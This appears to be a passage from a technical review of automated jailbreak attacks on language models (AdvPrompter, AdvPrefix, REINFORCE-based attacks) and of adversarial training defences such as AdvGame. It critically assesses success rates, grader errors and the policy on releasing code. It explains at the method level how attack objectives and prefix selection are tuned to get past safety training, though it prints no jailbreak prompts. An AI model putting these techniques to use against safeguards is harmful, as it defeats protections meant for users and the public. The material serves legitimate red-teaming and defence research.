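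Di, He and colleagues (2025) identify a likely reason in *ProAdvPrompter*. They argue that AdvPrompter often learns to avoid refusals by making the request innocent. In their example, the suffix turns a request about a bomb into one for a cake recipe, and the target model writes out the recipe. The abstracts of both AdvPrompter versions say the suffixes hide the request "without changing its meaning", but evidently some do change it. This can happen because a harmless, readable suffix can lower both terms of the loss. Di and colleagues don't measure how often it happens, but the StrongREJECT scores suggest that this, or something like it, is common.

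Their own attacker model keeps AdvPrompter's search but puts each request into a handwritten template that specifies the desired answer. A second stage fine-tunes the model only on suffixes that worked. They report an ASR@10 of 99.68% on Llama2-7b-chat and 97.12% on Llama-3-8B. Much of the gain may come from the template. Without a learned suffix, the template scored 99% to 100% on both Vicuna models and Mistral-7b, again measured by a check for refusals. On these weaker target models, it did at least as well as any of the optimized suffixes.

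### AdvPrefix: choosing a better opening

A suffix can leave the request intact and still fail, because the target model may produce the expected opening words and then nothing harmful. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, trace this to the affirmative prefix. They ran 800 GCG attacks on four models, using 50 requests from AdvBench, and labelled every response by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed because the response was a refusal, was incomplete (often just the opening words), or was unfaithful, meaning off-topic, vague or unrealistic.

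The newer models were less likely to refuse outright. In one set of GCG attacks, 72% of Llama-2's responses were refusals, compared with 46% for Llama-3, 48% for Llama-3.1 and 4% for Gemma-2. A checker that looks only for refusals could therefore report a 96% success rate on Gemma-2, although only 11% of the attacks really succeeded. Graders based on language models also made mistakes. For Gemma-2, some gave a success rate near 40%, compared with 10% from the hand labels. When a model answered a request about planting a bomb with gardening advice, StrongREJECT scored the response 0.93 out of 1. StrongREJECT was still the most accurate of the three existing graders the team tested, but the team had chosen its pass mark to fit their own labels, which favours it.

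Zhu and colleagues find two faults in the usual prefix. One is that it doesn't specify what the attacker wants. Lowering the loss reduced refusals but hardly changed the total number of failures, because incomplete and unfaithful answers replaced the refusals. When the team skipped the search and forced the target model to begin with the prefix, refusals disappeared but most attacks still failed, so a better search could not fix the problem.

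The other fault is that the prefix is hard to elicit. It is the same for every target model, even one that normally starts its answers differently. Changing only the opening words to suit Llama-3 gave lower losses and more successes.

Their remedy is to choose prefixes for each target model and request. Other models, which their makers have trained not to refuse, write the candidates. The team then ranks these by two criteria:

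- **The answer that follows.** They force the target model to start with the candidate prefix, let it finish many times, and measure the share of complete, faithful and harmful answers, s.
- **The ease of eliciting it.** They compute the probability p that the target model gives to the prefix before any optimization of the prompt.

The criteria often conflict, because a longer prefix tends to lead to better answers but is less likely to appear. The ranking combines them as w log s + log p, where w is a weight. Suppose one prefix has s = 90% and p = one in a million, and another has s = 60% and p = one in a thousand. The first ranks higher only if w is above about 17. An attacker with a stronger search can use a larger w. The attack can also target several prefixes at once by summing their probabilities, since any one of them is enough.

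The new prefixes fit into existing attacks without other changes. These are the success rates for GCG with the usual prefix and with one selected prefix:

| Target model | Suffix only | Whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.1 → 38.6 | 42.1 → 72.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.4 → 69.7 | 14.1 → 79.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.5 → 53.5 | 47.0 → 58.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.5 → 51.0 | 7.4 → 51.2 |

*Percent, December 2024, by the team's own grader.*

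Zhu and colleagues' headline result, kept in the version published at NeurIPS 2025, is the rise in success rate from 14% to 80% on Llama-3. This is the largest gain in the table, and it applies when GCG generates the whole prompt. On Llama-3.1, the same change adds only 12 points. When GCG adds just a suffix, as in most earlier work, the rate on Llama-3 rises from 16% to 70%.

The same grader helped choose the prefixes and then scored the attacks, so the method could have learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. The team checked for this by scoring the attacks with the three existing graders, and the improvements held. They also had a language model compare the jailbroken model's responses with those of a model trained not to refuse. The jailbroken model's response was more harmful in about 10% of comparisons with the usual prefix and in 30% to 50% with the new prefixes. But Zhu and colleagues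 note that no response contained materially harmful information beyond what was already on the internet. The attacks therefore show that the safety training failed, but not that the answers would help anyone do harm.

### Attacks without a fixed opening

In slides on the work of Paulus and colleagues, Amos writes that a hard-coded target string "can only go so far" and gives two alternatives. One is to search over target strings, as AdvPrefix does. The other is to have a language model judge the whole answer, though this makes the loss non-differentiable.

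*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) takes the second route and handles the difficulty with a standard reinforcement learning technique. The attack tries to maximize the average of r(y), the judge's score for an answer y, over the answers the target model would give to a prompt. The gradient of that average equals the average of r(y) ∇ log p(y | prompt). The derivative applies only to the target model's probabilities, so the judge can be any program that returns a score. The attack can estimate the gradient by sampling answers and scoring them with the judge.

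This objective adapts to each target model without anyone writing a prefix. The search also takes more computation, because every estimate requires sampling answers long enough to judge, which is why Zhu and colleagues stayed with prefixes. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports that the new objective doubled the success rate on Llama 3. Against a version with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content, the rate rose from 2% to 50%. The Llama 3 result isn't directly comparable with AdvPrefix's, because the two teams used different graders.

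Both results show that a low attack success rate can be misleading. A developer who tested Llama-3 with GCG and the usual prefix would have measured about 14% and might have called the model fairly robust. GCG with a better objective reached 80%. Grading mistakes can inflate the success rate and a poor objective lowers it, but these errors can't be relied on to cancel out.

### The age of the target models

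All the target models named here are old as of December 2026. Vicuna, Llama 2 and the tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2023, and Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 date from 2024. Most are also small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The success rates therefore can't be used as estimates for current models. A ranking of attacks on Vicuna may not hold for newer models either, since the order differs between target models in the 2024 results.

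The lessons about measurement are likely to last longer, because they concern the loss and the grader more than any particular model. Grading became harder within about a year with the shift from Llama-2, which mostly refused, to Gemma-2, which mostly gave useless answers. Paulus and colleagues tested AdvPrompter only against models on their own, not against systems in which a second model screens prompts and responses. A readable suffix that passes a perplexity filter could still fail against such a system.

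## Whether training on generated attacks makes models safer

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvPrompter as a source of training data for two of their target models, Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7b. For each target, they used the attacker model that had done best against it to generate 2,000 adversarial prompts, and paired each prompt with a refusal. They then fine-tuned the target on these pairs for one pass.

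| Target model | ASR@6 | ASR@1 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 81.8 → 3.8 | 43.3 → 0.9 | 47.1 → 46.9 |
| Mistral-7b | 93.3 → 1.9 | 58.7 → 0.0 | 59.4 → 59.1 |

*Before → after fine-tuning, in percent, on the validation requests, April 2024.*

Before the fine-tuning, AdvPrompter jailbroke Vicuna-7b on about 85 of the 104 validation requests when given six attempts at each. Afterward, it succeeded on about four. The models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed.

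### What the first experiment leaves out

The prompts in this test came from the same attacker model that had supplied the training data, so a low success rate is not surprising. The team therefore retrained the attacker model against the hardened target models. The new attacks were about a third as effective as attacks on the original models, a much smaller improvement than the one in the table. For Vicuna-7b, a third of the original ASR@1 is about 14%. At that rate, at least one of six independent attempts would succeed about 60% of the time. Real attempts would probably do somewhat worse, but an attacker who can retrain and retry still gets through fairly often.

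The grading method was also biased towards the defence. The experiment used the keyword check, which looks for refusal phrases, and the fine-tuning had taught the models to write them. A response that apologized and then complied would have counted as safe.

MMLU also doesn't measure whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests. A model can pick the right answer to a chemistry question and still refuse to tell a user how to store bleach. All 2,000 training prompts called for a refusal, so the data included no examples of requests the models should keep answering.

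The 2024 abstract says that the fine-tuning makes models more robust. The 2025 version by Paulus and colleagues calls it "a promising strategy", which better fits results from two small models and one kind of attack. In the slides on this work, Amos writes that there "could be much better defenses" and that this one is "just an easy one to explore".

### How AdvGame trains the two models together

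The obvious next step was to keep training the attacker and target models in turn. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach, which trains each model against a fixed opponent, is inefficient and can be unstable. In AdvGame, which the team first posted in December 2025, both models update at every step, so each faces the other's current behaviour.

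The 2024 paper suggested doing this through self-play, in which one model is both attacker and target, as in the existing method Self-RedTeam. AdvGame uses separate models because a model that writes harmful attacks when prompted is already unsafe as a target. Because the two roles conflict, a shared model might also learn to refuse to write attacks.

Each round starts with a request that a dataset labels harmful or harmless. The attacker model receives the request and its label, then rewrites the request while keeping its intent. The target model receives only the rewritten prompt. It should answer if the original request was harmless and deflect if it was harmful. Deflecting means engaging with the subject and offering safe related information. A bare refusal counts as a weak deflection under the judge's instructions.

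In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the attacker model would earn a reward whenever the target model did badly. It could then win by making the target model produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a useful answer. The team argues that this makes the attacker's task too easy and teaches the target model little. AdvGame gives the attacker model a different goal:

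| Original request | Target model's goal | Attacker model's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflection | Compliance |
| Harmless | Compliance | Deflection |

Neither model now benefits from gibberish. The attacker model has to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful, and a target model that refuses everything does badly on the harmless requests. The reasoning is persuasive, but the team doesn't report a run of AdvGame with zero-sum rewards. Self-RedTeam is zero-sum, but it also shares parameters between the roles, so comparing AdvGame with it can't separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of sharing parameters.

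The rewards come from comparisons made by another language model, the judge:

1. The attacker model writes two versions of the request. The judge checks whether each keeps the original meaning, and a version that doesn't can never win.
2. The target model writes two responses to each faithful version, and the judge picks the better response.
3. The judge compares the winning responses to the two versions, and so decides which version worked better for the attacker.
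4. Both models update to make their winning texts more likely and their losing texts less likely.

AdvPrompter had no equivalent of the meaning check.

The team prefers comparisons to scores because language models are better at choosing between two answers than at grading one on a fixed scale, and bad grades invite reward hacking. A standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, links the two. It treats each response y as having a hidden reward R(y) and sets the chance that y beats y′ to

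P(y beats y′) = σ(R(y) − R(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A response with one more unit of reward should therefore win about 73% of the time. With this assumption, the target model can learn from wins and losses alone. For a prompt x with winning response y_w and losing response y_l, its loss is

−log σ( β [ log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) ] )

π is the target model, π_ref is the same model before training, and β is 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. If training makes the winning response ten times as likely and the losing response a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49. The attacker model's loss has the same form, with prompts in place of responses. Both losses derive from an objective that penalizes moving far from the starting model, and this penalty also keeps the attacks readable.

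The team shows that the game has a unique equilibrium if each model can set its output probabilities separately for every input, which real networks can't do. The ideal target model in the proof also has access to the original request and its label, while the trained model has to infer both from a prompt written to mislead it.

### Safety and usefulness after AdvGame

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both released in 2024, on 16 high-end graphics processors for up to 48 hours. The ordinary Llama model refused to write attacks, so the team used a public copy with the refusals removed as the attacker. In most of the safety tests, GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful.

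| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| *Attack success (lower is better)* | | |
| HarmBench, with stored jailbreaks | 31.6 / 16.8 / 4.7 | 25.0 / 14.9 / 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 69.6 / 41.1 / 8.5 | 58.6 / 11.5 / 6.4 |
| WildGuardTest, with stored jailbreaks | 38.6 / 22.0 / 1.2 | 29.7 / 9.8 / 2.1 |
| Do Anything Now (DAN) | 36.3 / 36.3 / 10.3 | 49.3 / 32.3 / 42.0 |
| *Harmless requests answered (higher is better)* | | |
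| WildJailbreak, harmless | 100.0 / 98.4 / 94.4 | 98.8 / 72.8 / 69.9 |
| XSTest, harmless | 82.4 / 82.8 / 81.2 | 84.4 / 75.6 / 88.0 |
| *General ability (higher is better)* | | |
| MMLU | 71.8 / 71.9 / 71.8 | 69.3 / 64.8 / 69.1 |
| ArenaHard | 55.5 / 52.2 / 61.3 | 33.6 / 13.6 / 41.0 |

*Original model / Self-RedTeam / AdvGame's main version, in percent, May 2026.*

Qwen's results are good on almost every measure. Attack success falls steeply on all four tests, and the model still answers most harmless requests. It also improves on ArenaHard, in which a language model judges answers to hard questions.

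Llama's results are mixed. XSTest contains harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer, and Llama answers slightly more of these than before training. But the share of requests it answers in the harmless part of WildJailbreak, which contains innocent requests phrased like jailbreaks, falls from 98.8% to 69.9%. AdvGame attributes this drop to a weak attacker model, which rarely found harmless prompts that were hard to recognize as harmless. Self-RedTeam shows a similar gap between Qwen and Llama, which fits that explanation. AdvGame suggests that adding varied harmless prompts of this kind to the training data would probably help, but leaves them out to study the game by itself.

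Attack success can't be the only measure of safety. With a variant trained on absolute scores, Llama had an attack success rate of just 0.3% on DAN, but it answered only 45.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests.

The team also trained versions of the Qwen model with one ingredient removed. These are the attack success rates:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
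| Attacker model does not improve | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores each response alone | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No averaging of recent parameters | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

In the second row, the attacker model learned to write prompts in the right format but not to get better at jailbreaking. The target model still became nearly as safe on HarmBench, although attacks succeeded about twice as often on WildJailbreak. The last row removes a stabilizing technique that generates the training texts with a running average of each model's recent parameters instead of the newest version. Removing either this technique or the side-by-side judging did more damage than stopping the attacker model from improving. An adapting attacker therefore helps, but most of AdvGame's gain on Qwen doesn't depend on it, which weakens the case that joint training is the main reason for the improvement.

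### Attacks that the training did not include

The AdvGame paper tests whether the robustness carries over to other attacks by running three published ones directly against the trained models, using HarmBench requests. PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly based on the target model's answers, and GCG produces unreadable suffixes.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
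| PAIR | 45.0 → 7.2 | 42.5 → 9.1 |
| TAP | 48.8 → 10.0 | 49.0 → 12.8 |
| GCG | 61.6 → 25.3 | 42.8 → 24.4 |

*Attack success in percent, original model → AdvGame.*

AdvGame never trained on PAIR or TAP, so some of its robustness carries over to other readable attacks. GCG still succeeds on about a quarter of the requests. On Qwen, Self-RedTeam resisted GCG slightly better, with an attack success rate of 23.4%. The team chose to limit AdvGame to natural-language attacks and suggests perplexity filters for attacks that aren't. That works for a company running its own service, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the filter. GCG's measured success rates may also be too low, because the team used default settings and the AdvPrefix experiments had shown how much a better target prefix can help GCG.

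DAN is a harder case because its jailbreaks are readable, and people wrote them and shared them online. AdvGame lowered their success rate on Llama only from 49.3% to 42.0%. Three other defences, which their developers applied to the closely related Llama 3 8B, brought it to 1% or less:

| Test | LifelongSA | Circuit breakers | Latent adversarial training | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, attack success | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
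| HarmBench, attack success | 1.3 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 11.2 | 48.4 | 68.0 | 69.9 |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 59.2 | 82.4 | 62.0 | 88.0 |
| ArenaHard | 4.4 | 22.1 | 20.7 | 41.0 |

LifelongSA, which trains an attacker and a target in alternating rounds, is the safest of the four on HarmBench but nearly useless on harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. AdvGame does better on usefulness, but the difference may not come from the alternating rounds, since LifelongSA also uses a different training method and a slightly different base model.

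Latent adversarial training, like circuit breakers, works on a model's internal activations instead of on prompts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* is motivated by earlier research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly suppresses harmful capabilities without removing them. If so, a new style of prompt may bring them back. A related approach from 2024 trained models on small continuous changes to the vectors that represent tokens. Such changes are faster to find than adversarial prompts. Training on them made five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters more resistant to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, so robustness to one kind of attack can carry over to a quite different kind.

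Models trained on generated attacks often don't become robust enough to other attacks. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues report in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to tricks as simple as putting a request in the past tense or translating it. They argue that the training minimizes the loss on its own examples but covers too little of the range of prompts people might write. This problem is especially serious for amortized attacks, because an attacker model tends to repeat whatever worked during its own training, so 2,000 of its prompts may contain far fewer different ideas.

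Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) found that optimized attack strings transferred poorly and inconsistently among 13 open models, so a developer can't count on strings found on another company's model to expose weaknesses in its own. They also found that models aligned by preference optimization, the kind of training AdvGame uses, resisted these strings much better than models aligned by fine-tuning. Some of AdvGame's advantage over simple fine-tuning on refusals may therefore come from preference optimization and not from the game.

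In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied how more computing power affects attacks and defences across several model families and types of attack. Giving the attacker more computation steadily raised the success rate, even against models with adversarial training, and attacks improved faster than defences for every model they studied. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more computation to become robust. From these trends, they conclude that large, adversarially trained models might eventually give defenders the advantage. They tested the models on classification tasks, where a model chooses a label, so the rates may differ for chat assistants.

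Researchers who design a new attack for each defence have repeatedly broken defences that looked strong against a fixed set of prompts. AdvPrompter applied a version of this test by retraining its attacker model against the hardened target models. AdvGame reports no equivalent test. With ten attempts, its attacker model succeeds on 11.3% of HarmBench requests against the finished Qwen model, down from 55.6% against the original, but that attacker stopped training at the same step as its opponent. An attacker that continued training against the finished model would probably do better, but the published figures don't show by how much.

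### Releasing the attack code

The code for AdvPrompter, AdvPrefix and AdvGame is public. In their summary for general readers, Paulus and colleagues defend releasing it by saying that companies and researchers can use AdvPrompter to "stress-test their own systems" and build safer ones. But people who want harmful answers can use the same code. AdvPrompter's speed helps both attackers and developers, but developers have to deal with every prompt that works, while an attacker needs only one.

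AdvGame's impact statement is more cautious about the training's outputs. It recommends keeping attack prompts, training records and trained attacker models in "controlled settings for authorized testing and iteration". But the training code is public, so withholding a trained attacker model mainly means that others would have to repeat a run of at most two days on 16 processors, which would deter a casual user but not a well-funded one.

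For models with public weights, the code probably adds little to the danger, because people who want harmful answers can get them without training an attacker model. The copy of Llama 3.1 with its refusals removed is free to download. In the AdvGame team's tests, it gave harmful answers to 78.1% of HarmBench requests without any jailbreak, compared with 15.3% for the original.

Closed services are more exposed because outsiders can't alter the weights and have to rely on prompts. AdvPrompter's prompts transferred to the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But the provider of a closed service can retrain its model once an attack is public. Outside researchers then need working attack code to check whether the retrained model resists attackers who adapt.
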